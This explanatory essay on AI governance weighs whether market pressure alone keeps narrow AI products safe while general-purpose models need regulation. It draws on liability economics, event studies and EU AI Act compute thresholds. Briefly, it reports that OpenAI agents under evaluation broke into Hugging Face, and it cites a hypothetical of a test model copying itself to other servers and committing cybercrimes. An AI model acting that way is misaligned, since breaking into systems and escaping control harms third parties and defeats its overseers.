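# Whether Market Incentives Alone Can Constrain Narrow AI Products but Not General-Purpose Systems

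## The claim, its terms and who disputes it

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) product is software that uses AI for one task or a few related tasks, such as flagging fraudulent card payments or reading X-rays, and customers buy it for that purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many unrelated tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Frontier laboratories are the companies and research groups that train the most capable general-purpose models.

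A common claim in AI policy holds that commercial pressure alone keeps narrow AI products acceptably safe, but that general-purpose models and the laboratories behind them need something more, such as safety regulation, outside inspection or new liability rules. The claim has no standard statement. US budget officials and economists of product safety have supplied much of the reasoning about narrow products, usually without the word "alone". AI governance researchers and, in part, the laboratories themselves have supplied the reasoning about general-purpose models. The two halves of the claim are independent, and people have accepted both, only one, or neither.

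### Two senses of "alone"

Much of the disagreement is about what "alone" means. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) traces a company's incentives to make safe products to three sources: market forces, liability law, and regulation by industry or government. In the strict sense, "market incentives alone" means only market forces, so the firm has no safety rules to follow and no damages to pay when somebody gets hurt. In the broad sense, the phrase excludes only rules written specially for AI, and the ordinary law of contract, fraud and injury still applies.

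Suppose a hospital buys software that reads scans, and the software misses a tumour. Market incentives in the strict sense include the hospital's ability to cancel its subscription and warn other hospitals. The broad sense also includes the patient's ability to sue and the hospital's ability to pursue the seller for breach of contract, both of which a prudent seller will consider before release. Anyone who cites the caution prompted by these legal risks as proof that markets work is crediting the market with an effect of the courts.

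The same difficulty affects evidence from other industries. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also benefit from getting to market quickly, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that external regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made firms in established industries bear more of the cost of failures. Safe drugs and cars are therefore weak evidence for the claim in its strict sense.

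Frontier laboratories do not now work under market forces alone either, so for them the strict sense is hypothetical. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball complains that the US government is restricting the release of new models.

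### How a market disciplines a seller

The claim relies on market pressure, meaning the gains and losses that reach a firm through its customers, rivals, investors and staff, without a safety rule or a court order. Its basic mechanism is price. Suppose a program is worth $100 to each buyer if it never fails, but has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that costs the buyer $2,000. A buyer who knows this expects to lose $20 and will pay at most $80. If the seller can halve the chance of failure by spending $5 per copy on testing, the expected loss falls to $10, the buyer will pay up to $90, and the seller comes out $5 ahead. Economists call such spending "care", and the seller here gains from more of it as long as an extra dollar reduces the buyer's expected loss by more than a dollar. Askell and colleagues report from the economic literature that, in a well-functioning market where companies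 and consumers both have perfect information about a product's expected harm, companies invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

In this example, the mechanism fails if the buyer doesn't know that failures happen or if the $2,000 loss falls on a stranger. The buyer then pays $100 whether or not the product is tested, so the seller loses the $5 spent on testing.

Having to charge less is the milder penalty for selling a less safe product. If a rival offers something safer, the seller may lose the sale entirely. A visible failure can also damage the firm's reputation and reduce sales of its sound products, although Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the link between failures and lost reputation is less simple. Reputation matters most to a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years, and less to a start-up that hopes to be bought soon.

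Staff matter too, since employees at technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build. If engineers are scarce, a firm that drives them out by cutting corners has to pay to replace them and may lose their skills to a competitor. Askell and colleagues regard the purely profit-driven company as an unrealistic worst case, and warn that treating companies that way can make them so. They do not discuss investors, but similar reasoning applies. Investors who foresee recalls and lost customers will want a higher return or put their money elsewhere, though those who see a large prize for arriving first may instead reward haste.

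### Where the claim comes from

The claim about narrow products has a precedent in US federal policy. On 17 November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (memorandum M-21-06) to the heads of federal departments and agencies. OMB told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. The guidance focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialised tasks by extracting information from data.

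An earlier draft of the memorandum, which OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* announced on 13 January 2020, expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI from its scope. The draft described this as more theoretical AI that might be conscious, match people across many domains, or improve its own abilities. The final memorandum still focuses on narrow AI, but its statement of scope omits the express exclusion.

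M-21-06 supports the claim only in the broad sense, because it sets a presumption against new rules for narrow AI while existing law stays in force. OMB set general AI aside in the draft as remote, and did not argue that it needed stricter treatment. The officials also did not trust narrow products to the market in the strict sense. They noted that the broader legal environment already applied to AI, named market failure (their example was one party knowing more than the other) as a possible reason to regulate, and asked for a tiered approach in which riskier applications receive closer attention. For lower risks, they allowed agencies to rely on disclosure, consumer education or no regulation.

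Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, argued that AI companies face the same incentives towards safety as other companies, but that these appear weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, its developers may misjudge it themselves, and the harm may fall on outsiders. These problems can also arise with narrow products. One of their own examples is software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its errors hurt the accused much more than the authority that buys the software.

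They did, however, give two reasons to worry more about general systems. People are likely to rely on such systems in more domains, including domains where failure does more damage, and this raises the chance of a failure that nobody can reverse. And if progress came in a sudden leap, a company might gain so large an advantage that the reactions of customers and courts would hardly matter to it. The sudden leap is a hypothesis, and Askell and colleagues treat it as one. The point about wider reliance needs no leap. (Most of their paper concerns competition, and the five factors that make cooperation between rival developers more likely.)

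### Four positions

OpenAI has taken a position close to the claim as usually stated, that market incentives are enough to constrain only narrow products. In its May 2023 post on governing superintelligence, it proposed oversight for the most powerful future systems while leaving companies free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. By 2026 it was conceding that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks, and was asking for publicly accountable standards and independent verification. Its position differs from the claim because it distinguishes weaker models from stronger ones, and a fairly weak model can still be general-purpose.

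Winter and Bullock reach a similar conclusion by analogy with nuclear technology. They argue that overregulation of nuclear power may have done great damage, but that hardly anyone would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market. They think "let the market handle it" is typically sound advice, but that a truly transformative general-purpose system would probably have military uses that make some government oversight unavoidable. For now, they want governments to build regulatory capacity but avoid overregulating. Their argument applies only if such systems arrive, and it rests more on military power than on generality, since a narrow program for designing weapons would raise the same worry.

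Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, disputed the claim in 2023, arguing that markets and ordinary engineering are enough to constrain both kinds of system. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them," he told The Hub, a Canadian publication, before a public debate that June, and so nobody without bad intentions has an incentive to build dangerous machines. He compared AI to the turbojet, which nobody could have made safe in 1930, before it was invented, but which engineers later made extremely reliable. If AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, he argued, developers would stop, as they had with nuclear-powered cars. Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) quotes him making the point more bluntly in Paris a few days earlier: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

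The argument is strong where the danger is visible and falls on the buyer, as is roughly true of turbojets. But government authorities certify civil jet engines, so the analogy can't show what the market would have achieved without that oversight. LeCun's other example of restraint, a nuclear rocket programme called Project Orion, was by his own account a government project, and no customer could ever have refused it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in *Munk AI debate* (2023). An onlooker may say that fire seldom spreads through cities, but the fire chief can't take that for granted, because the chief's work keeps it true. In other words, LeCun assumes that the safety work will be done, which is the point in dispute. The researcher David Krueger wrote in an online comment on the same debate that safety from extinction is a common good, so one should expect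 companies to provide too little of it. Max Tegmark, who argued against LeCun in the debate, told The Hub that commercial pressure had already led developers to connect their systems to the internet and teach them to code, despite years of advice not to.

LeCun's later remarks are in tension with his argument. In 2023 he called language models of the ChatGPT type "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years. In 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he complained that the laboratories were all still pursuing the same kind of model and that none could risk deviating. A company that cannot risk departing from its rivals' research agenda may find it no easier to stop for the sake of safety, though LeCun was talking about research directions and regards these models as too limited to be a grave threat.

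Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, also favours leaving both kinds of system largely to the market, but in the broad sense. Under his "permissionless innovation", as Winter and Bullock describe it, government would enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards. His position is easier to defend than LeCun's because it does not rely on customers alone.

Others hold that markets alone are not enough to constrain either narrow or general-purpose AI. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, argued that people will mistake AI services for friends, that the corporations in control will exploit the mistake, and that government must therefore regulate the organisations that control and use AI. He wrote of trustworthy AI that "the market will not provide this on its own" (quoted in Mill's *Schneier on AI*, 2023). Schneier (2025), in a later column also titled *AI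 and Trust*, again said that trustworthy AI depends on a government mandate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee that regulation has "a huge role to play" in keeping AI safe and under control, in both the short and long term (Russell, 2023). He was speaking of AI in general, so his testimony applies to narrow products only by implication. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (2026) also objects that when industry alone decides which risks are acceptable, private companies are choosing values on everyone else's behalf, a problem that better information would not solve.

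Another view reverses the claim, holding that some uses of AI need rules and the models themselves do not. LeCun moved towards this view in January 2026, when he gave evidence to a group of British parliamentarians. According to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026), he opposed any regulation of research and development, saying it would let large technology companies capture the regulators, but he wanted regulation wherever a deployed system "may have a big impact on people's rights". Many such systems are narrow. A commentary in Fortune (2026) disputes the related assumption that regulators can determine risk from a model's capabilities before anyone has watched it in use.

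Part of what divides these people is a forecast. Winter and Bullock observe that confidence in the market typically depends, at least tacitly, on doubt about how capable AI will become, and LeCun, who expects little from language models, fits the description. The rest concerns matters that differ from one system to the next, and about which it is possible to ask directly:

- What kind of system is it, and what can it do beyond its advertised purpose?
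- Are the people it might harm the same people who pay for it?
- Can buyers tell a safe version from an unsafe one?
- Could the seller pay for the worst harm it might cause?
- Do rivals reward care or punish it?
- Which company in the supply chain pays for safety?
- Is there a product on sale for the market to judge?

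## Decide what kind of system is being judged

Anyone applying the claim to a real system has to say first whether the system is narrow or general-purpose, and those two labels are too few. Many products that do one job run on a model that can do thousands of others, and a laboratory may work for months on a model that nobody outside can buy. Four kinds cover most cases: a narrow product whose developer trained it for its task, a product built on a general-purpose model, the general-purpose model itself, and a laboratory's research towards broader abilities. Three questions sort them:

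1. Does anyone outside the developer use the system, or depend on work done with it? If not, and the developer is trying to widen the system's abilities, the case is laboratory research.
2. Are outsiders getting a model on which they can build things of their own? If it performs many unrelated tasks competently, the case is a general-purpose model.
3. If outsiders are getting a finished product, what does it run on? If the developer trained the software for the product's task and it can do little else, it is a narrow product. If it runs on a general-purpose model, it is a product built on one, and the model needs a separate judgement.

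A general chatbot is hard to classify. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. ChatGPT is a finished product, but it gives the user most of what the model can do, so it makes sense to judge the two together. The same company may also sell a narrow tool and be training an unreleased model. The answer for one of these three cases doesn't carry over to the others.

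### What each test measures

The quickest test is intended use, meaning what the seller says the system is for. EU officials rely on it to decide which applications are "high-risk" under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, they would determine a system's purpose from its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Because the seller writes all of these, the draft limits what a seller can achieve by careful wording. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, officials will treat those uses as intended. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software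 counts as a safety component whatever the provider calls it, because its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning.

A system's intended use is a better indication of where it might do harm than of how general it is. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, and a narrow product can do all three.

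The better test of generality is the range of tasks the system performs competently. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that a narrow system needs retraining before it can do anything new, whereas a general-purpose system can do things nobody trained it to do and can learn new tasks while in use. He also distinguishes the two by predictability. A chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it turned out to have abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Someone judging a system can therefore ask whether its developer could have listed in advance the kinds of things it does.

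The training task can be a misleading guide to how general a system is. Some people call language models narrow because they learn only to predict words. Aguirre replies that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

The AI Act's legal definition also relies on the range of tasks. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other systems, regardless of how its provider markets it. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory's unreleased model can therefore be extremely capable without legally being a general-purpose model. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model internally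 can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

"Significant" and "wide" have no numerical definitions. The European Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible, and chose a substitute that companies can calculate. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The total is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, and 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large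 dataset. The Commission singled out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. In July 2026 Mayer Brown still gave 10^23 as the current figure.

The Commission's examples show that the criterion is only a presumption. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and turns speech into text meets both conditions, but it is not general-purpose if it does only transcription well. A chess model trained with the same compute fails the language condition and is also narrow. A model below the compute threshold is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The range of tasks always determines whether a model is general-purpose, and officials and companies can use the compute figure to decide which models to examine first.

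When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the Act's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, and another 126 that might be above it. Most general-purpose models are therefore not frontier models. GPT-4, which Aguirre puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, used some 200 times that threshold. The Act has a second threshold for the most capable models, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes "systemic risk". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass a threshold dating from 2023, evidently this higher one, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

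Any such figure will become outdated. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from further training after the main run and from giving a model more computing time when someone uses it, so the size of the main training run is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Aguirre, who nonetheless wants legal caps on compute, calls it "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk".

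### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's own proposal is to stop treating generality as the only thing that matters. He would rate a system on three properties:

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight | self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
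| Generality | it has a wide scope, does tasks nobody trained it for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing system MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| Intelligence | it matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Oversight would then rise with the number of properties in which a system is strong. A system weak in all three would face no special requirements, and one strong in all three would face the strictest requirements short of prohibition. A separate cap on compute would prohibit the very largest systems, whatever their ratings. Aguirre argues that the most acute dangers come from combining all three properties, because only humans have combined them so far and a system that did could replace people wholesale.

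The scheme helps in judging the claim because it separates a general but weak assistant from a general system that outperforms experts and acts alone. Both are "general-purpose", but it would be odd if market pressure worked equally well on both. OpenAI drew a similar distinction when it proposed exempting models below a capability threshold from licensing.

The ratings need regular revision, though. Autonomy is the least stable of the three, because a developer can often add it later by giving a model tools and a program that keeps it working towards a goal. Aguirre allows for this by counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it autonomous. He also concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others.

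### Three hard cases

Bengio and colleagues mention a bespoke customer-service chatbot that one company designs and another company's general-purpose system powers. The bot is narrow by intended use, since it answers questions about deliveries and refunds. Whether it is also narrow by range of tasks depends on how well its owner has restricted it. If a customer can get it to write code or give medical advice, the owner is offering more than it advertises. Under the procedure, the bot counts as a product built on a general-purpose model, and the judge should also examine the model.

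According to the Commission's FAQ, adapting the model makes the bot's owner a model provider in EU law only if the adaptation uses more than one-third of the compute that went into training the original. Hardly any company setting up a help desk will use close to that much. For a model the size of GPT-4, a third is nearly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 70 times the amount at which the Commission presumes that a new model is general-purpose.

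Suppose a social network has trained a recommender system to do one thing, choose which posts each user sees, and a billion people use it. The system is narrow by intended use and by range of tasks. The Commission's criterion doesn't cover it either, however much compute its training took, because it doesn't generate language or pictures. It also can't pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act's rules on models, which reserve that term for the most advanced general-purpose models. Aguirre's scheme gives a less definite result, since it is debatable whether ranking posts without human review is a complex action. But none of his properties measures how many people a system reaches.

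The recommender is a narrow product, but the judge has to consider its size separately, because a narrow product can have many users. If this one seriously harms one in a million of its billion users, it harms a thousand people.

Experts disagree about whether a protein-design model is narrow or general-purpose. Aguirre classes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow. Bengio and colleagues class its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this sort to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them, and designing short ring-shaped proteins. The two versions differ, but the disagreement is mostly about whether several tasks within one science amount to a "wide range". The compute test would not settle that disagreement, and would probably miss such a model.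 According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which is about 1/500 of the Commission's threshold.

For the purposes of the claim, a protein-design model is best treated as narrow because its developer can predict fairly well what sort of thing it will do. But it could still be dangerous if one of those things is helping someone design a toxin. Aguirre's scheme would give an expert, narrow and passive model a low rating because it is strong in only one property. He makes an exception for dangerous expertise, saying that an expert AI in virology should probably face stricter oversight even if it is narrow and passive. The exception is sensible, and it means that counting properties cannot replace asking what a system could do if misused.

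### Whether there is a line to draw

In his 2025 *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence*, Milton Mueller objects that no scientific line separates narrow from general AI. In the subtitle, he calls artificial general intelligence "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

The dispute over protein models supports him, and so does a similar one over image generators, which Bengio and colleagues count as general-purpose and Aguirre does not. The history of the Commission's threshold is stronger evidence. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison, records that the working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP and the final guidelines raised this tenfold, to 10^23. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic and non-profit research and did not represent the models the Act should cover. So officials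 had a view of who should be covered and set the threshold to fit it. Aguirre himself describes his categories as points on "continuous spectra".

The usual reply is that a matter of degree can still guide policy. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed, because the danger rises with speed and drivers need to know what the police will enforce. This reasoning holds as long as the quantity being measured rises with the danger and somebody moves the line when it stops doing so. Training compute tracks danger only roughly, and Bertuzzi's report casts doubt on whether anyone would move the line.

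Mueller's objection is stronger against a version of the claim in which market pressure works up to some level of generality and then stops. If generality comes in degrees, the strength of market pressure probably does too, for reasons only partly related to generality. A model that performs six related biology tasks is for most purposes closer to a narrow product than to a chatbot, and someone assessing it can say so without deciding whether it is "really" general.

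### What goes wrong when a case is misfiled

The easiest mistake is to treat a product built on a general-purpose model as a narrow one. People who do this assume that the product can do only the advertised task and that its seller could fix any fault, when the fault may lie in another company's model. The mistake can also hide the size of a problem. If a thousand firms build on the same model, one flaw may appear in all their products, and someone who examines each product separately will mistake it for a thousand small, unrelated defects.

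Sellers may have reasons to encourage misclassification. A company could divide a system that screens job applicants into several components, none of which appears to decide anything. Under the EU's draft guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, officials would assess those components together as one system, including when they are AI agents that coordinate their actions.

The opposite error, treating a narrow product as general-purpose, wastes money. A firm that sells transcription software would have to pay for tests of abilities its software doesn't have, and a small firm might give up. The White House budget office's warning against needlessly hampering innovation is most persuasive in such cases.

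Treating laboratory research as a product is probably the most serious mistake. An evaluator who does this will look for signs of market discipline, such as complaints, cancelled contracts or customers moving to a rival. An unreleased model has no customers, so there will be no such signs, and the evaluator may take their absence as evidence that the model is safe.

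## Find out whether the people harmed are the customers

Market pressure reaches a firm mostly through its customers, so it is strongest against harm to those customers. In the earlier example of a $100 program, the seller gained from testing only because the buyer bore the $2,000 loss. Most real products put both buyers and outsiders at risk, and a simple model shows how much the mix matters.

### A model of care

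Suppose that a firm spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does H dollars of harm. Customers bear a share t of the harm and third parties bear the rest. Well-informed customers will subtract their own expected loss, t·p(x)·H, from what they are willing to pay. If no law makes the firm pay for the rest, it does best by choosing the x that minimises

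x + t·p(x)·H

The best choice for society minimises x + p(x)·H, which counts all the harm. The firm stops spending when one more dollar of care would save its customers one dollar of expected loss, even if that dollar would save society as a whole far more.

The size of the gap depends on how quickly care reduces risk. A convenient assumption is that p(x) = p0·exp(−x/s). Here p0 is the probability of an accident with no care at all, and every further s dollars of care cuts the remaining probability by about 63 per cent. The slope of this curve is −p(x)/s, so the firm stops where t·H·p(x)/s = 1, and the accident probability that remains is

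p = s/(t·H)

When customers bear all the harm, t is 1 and the remaining probability is s/H, which is the socially best level. A firm whose customers bear 5 per cent of the harm leaves 20 times as much risk (1/0.05).

Suppose H is $100 million, p0 is 10 per cent and s is $100,000. The socially optimal spending is about $460,000, which would reduce the probability of harm to 0.1 per cent. The firm spends about $160,000, which leaves the probability at 2 per cent. Compared with the optimum, it saves $300,000 but adds $1.9 million to the expected harm, nearly all of which falls on third parties. The firm would spend nothing if its customers bore less than 1 per cent of the harm.

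The factor of 20 comes from the exponential curve. If doubling the spending only halved the risk, the same firm would leave the risk at about 4.5 times the best level, which is still too high but much less alarming. The model also leaves out the courts, which raise t whenever they make a firm compensate strangers.

One product can have several values of t, because its hazards fall on different people. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. Bad brakes endanger the driver as well as pedestrians, so a driver who pays for good ones also protects pedestrians. A softer bonnet helps only the pedestrian, and few drivers will pay extra for it. Anyone judging a system should therefore list its hazards separately and ask whether the precautions customers want for themselves against each one would also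 protect everybody else.

### Small accidents and catastrophes

The size of an accident matters as well as its victim. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, combines the two in a matrix. He calls harm to a firm's customers a product accident and harm to third parties a non-product accident, and he counts an accident as catastrophic if it is rare, sudden and costs more than $100 million. His AI examples are these:

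| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user comes to minor harm by following a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Catastrophic | A coding agent that one firm bought from another puts a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

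The last example was hypothetical when Trout wrote it, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coding agent is a less clear case than the table suggests. The firm that bought the agent is a customer, but the people who depend on the firm's platform are not, and they may lose more than the firm does.

Trout argues that market forces already do much to prevent product accidents, so liability and insurance have less to add. He thinks liability is critical for non-product accidents, because without it the firm can leave its victims to bear the losses. He thinks outside discipline is needed most for catastrophic non-product accidents, where market pressure is weak and people are especially bad at judging the risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and his article recommends compulsory insurance for frontier developers,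 so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the reasoning about customers and third parties is much older than his employer, and economists with no stake in AI insurance have reached the same view.

The matrix omits deliberate misuse because nobody can buy insurance against their own intentional attacks. That is reasonable in an article about insurance, but anyone assessing general-purpose models has to include misuse.

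### How well markets protect customers

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes the best-known modern case that markets can partly replace the courts in protecting customers. It gives examples of buyers abandoning products they believed were dangerous. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 per cent to 5 per cent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 per cent in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Safety can also attract buyers. It has allowed Volvo to charge more for its cars, and Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting them with parachutes.

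The Audi case is awkward evidence that markets can constrain unsafe products, because a US government study later found that the drivers were at fault. Customers act on what they believe about a product's safety, so sales of a safe product can collapse too. Polinsky and Shavell used the case only to show that beliefs about safety affect demand. They also accepted that customers respond less when harm is small, rare, hard to trace, hidden or many years away.

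They concluded that for many widely sold products, the costs of product liability (a manufacturer's liability to its own customers) may exceed its benefits. The press and regulators already watch such products closely, and legal expenses come to more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. But they were asking whether courts add much to markets and regulation combined, and they were thinking mainly of drugs and cars. Their article therefore gives little support to the strict claim that market incentives alone are enough.

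Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the examples were anecdotes, and that the Tylenol deaths resulted from criminal tampering rather than a defect. They also pointed out that markets react late. Defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits often uncover the facts that journalists then report, so without lawsuits the market might have less to react to.

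In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell denied that they wanted to end liability for all widely sold products. They accepted that lawsuits can inform the public, but thought this mattered less for popular products, whose faults are likely to come out anyway. They noted that their critics had cited no study in which product liability lowered accident rates. Studies of light aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines had found no measurable effect. Goldberg and Zipursky had already answered that such studies are few and rely on rough data. They cited interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said liability influenced product design more than either regulation or reputation did.

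Neither side has measured how much safety the market would produce without the other two forces. The point about delay seems most important for AI. A juice company's customers can learn from the first sixty illnesses, and most of them can switch brands before they are harmed. If an AI system's first failure is a catastrophe, customers learn of the danger too late for switching to help much.

The dispute was about injured customers. Even Polinsky and Shavell wanted the law to do more when strangers are at risk, because "market forces will not induce firms to increase safety" in those cases. They wrote that a pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. They also noted that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. One quarter's revenue is weak evidence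 because it depends on the price of oil, but researchers have since tested the idea on hundreds of cases.

### What share prices show

Those tests use a method called an event study. A researcher estimates how a company's shares usually move with the stock market. When bad news about the company breaks, the "abnormal return" is the difference between the actual change in its share price and the change that the usual pattern predicts. Suppose shares in a company worth $10 billion fall by 3 per cent on a day when the pattern predicts a fall of 1 per cent. The abnormal return is −2 per cent, so the news has cost shareholders $200 million. If fines, damages and repairs come to $150 million, the remaining $50 million is the reputational penalty, which reflects customers and others being less willing to deal with the firm.

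The method works only if investors first learned the news at that time, nothing else important happened to the company, and the researcher estimated the legal costs correctly. The reputational penalty is what remains after subtracting the other figures, so it includes any errors in them.

Product recalls are the natural test of whether markets punish companies for harming their customers. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls. This looks like market discipline at its strongest, although some of the extra loss may have reflected the expected cost of lawsuits.

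The result for cars has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses. Barber and Darrough (1996) did find significant losses. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* examined 201 US recalls between 1980 and 2016. The average abnormal return was not statistically significant over windows of either two or five days on each side of the announcement.

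Customers may care about safety even though the average is close to zero, because many recalls concern minor faults and a prompt recall may reassure buyers. Still, the evidence suggests that collapses like Audi's are exceptional and that an ordinary safety defect costs a carmaker's shareholders little. Even a large loss may not deter a firm that expects to escape notice. If a defect would cost the firm $200 million when discovered, and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss justifies spending only $20 million on precautions.

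The main study of harm to strangers is Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). The design and figures given here come from a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The economists collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when that report was of an allegation, and by 1.58 per cent when it was of formal charges.

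Investors clearly cared about the news, but they seem to have done so because of the legal penalties. In the 148 cases where the economists could compare losses with documented fines, legal penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of the violator's market value, more than the average loss in share value of 0.62 per cent. When they excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss was left over as a possible reputational penalty, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines had lost more share value, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

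Oddly, the legal penalties exceed the whole loss. Investors may have expected some of the penalties before the first report, or misjudged how large they would be. Either explanation makes the exact split between law and reputation doubtful. A comparison with fraud is more informative. According to Mirova, earlier work by the same economists attributed more than 90 per cent of the penalty for corporate fraud to lost reputation. Victims of fraud usually trade with the firm and can take their business elsewhere, but people living downstream of a factory usually don't trade with it.

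Mirova cautions that the pollution cases came from a single newspaper, which favours newsworthy cases, and that they predate social media and mainstream sustainable investing. Both developments might have made reputation matter more. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) checked this by reproducing the original result and then repeating the study on newer cases. Share values fell by less in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant.

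Most of what shareholders lost in these pollution cases came from legal penalties, which market pressure in the strict sense excludes. It is therefore sensible to assume that market pressure in this sense does little to protect third parties. The public may come to feel more strongly about a dangerous AI system than about a chemical leak, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Three narrow products

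If narrow products harmed only their buyers, this would support the part of the claim about narrow products. Some come close, such as the algorithm that Zillow, a US property website, used to help decide what to pay for houses it meant to resell. In 2021 Zillow found that it had been paying too much. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, closed its house-buying business and announced that it would cut about 25% of its staff. The people who sold their houses to Zillow had, if anything, gained from the error.

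Zillow's owners bore most of the loss, so t was close to 1 and the company had a strong reason to stop, which it did without any regulator telling it to. But that incentive was there from the start, and Zillow still misjudged how well it could forecast prices. The employees who lost their jobs also had no say in how far the company trusted its algorithm.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords fed it private data about their rents and vacancies and that the software helped them keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In December 2024 economists at the White House estimated that renters in buildings using such pricing software were paying an extra $70 a month on average.

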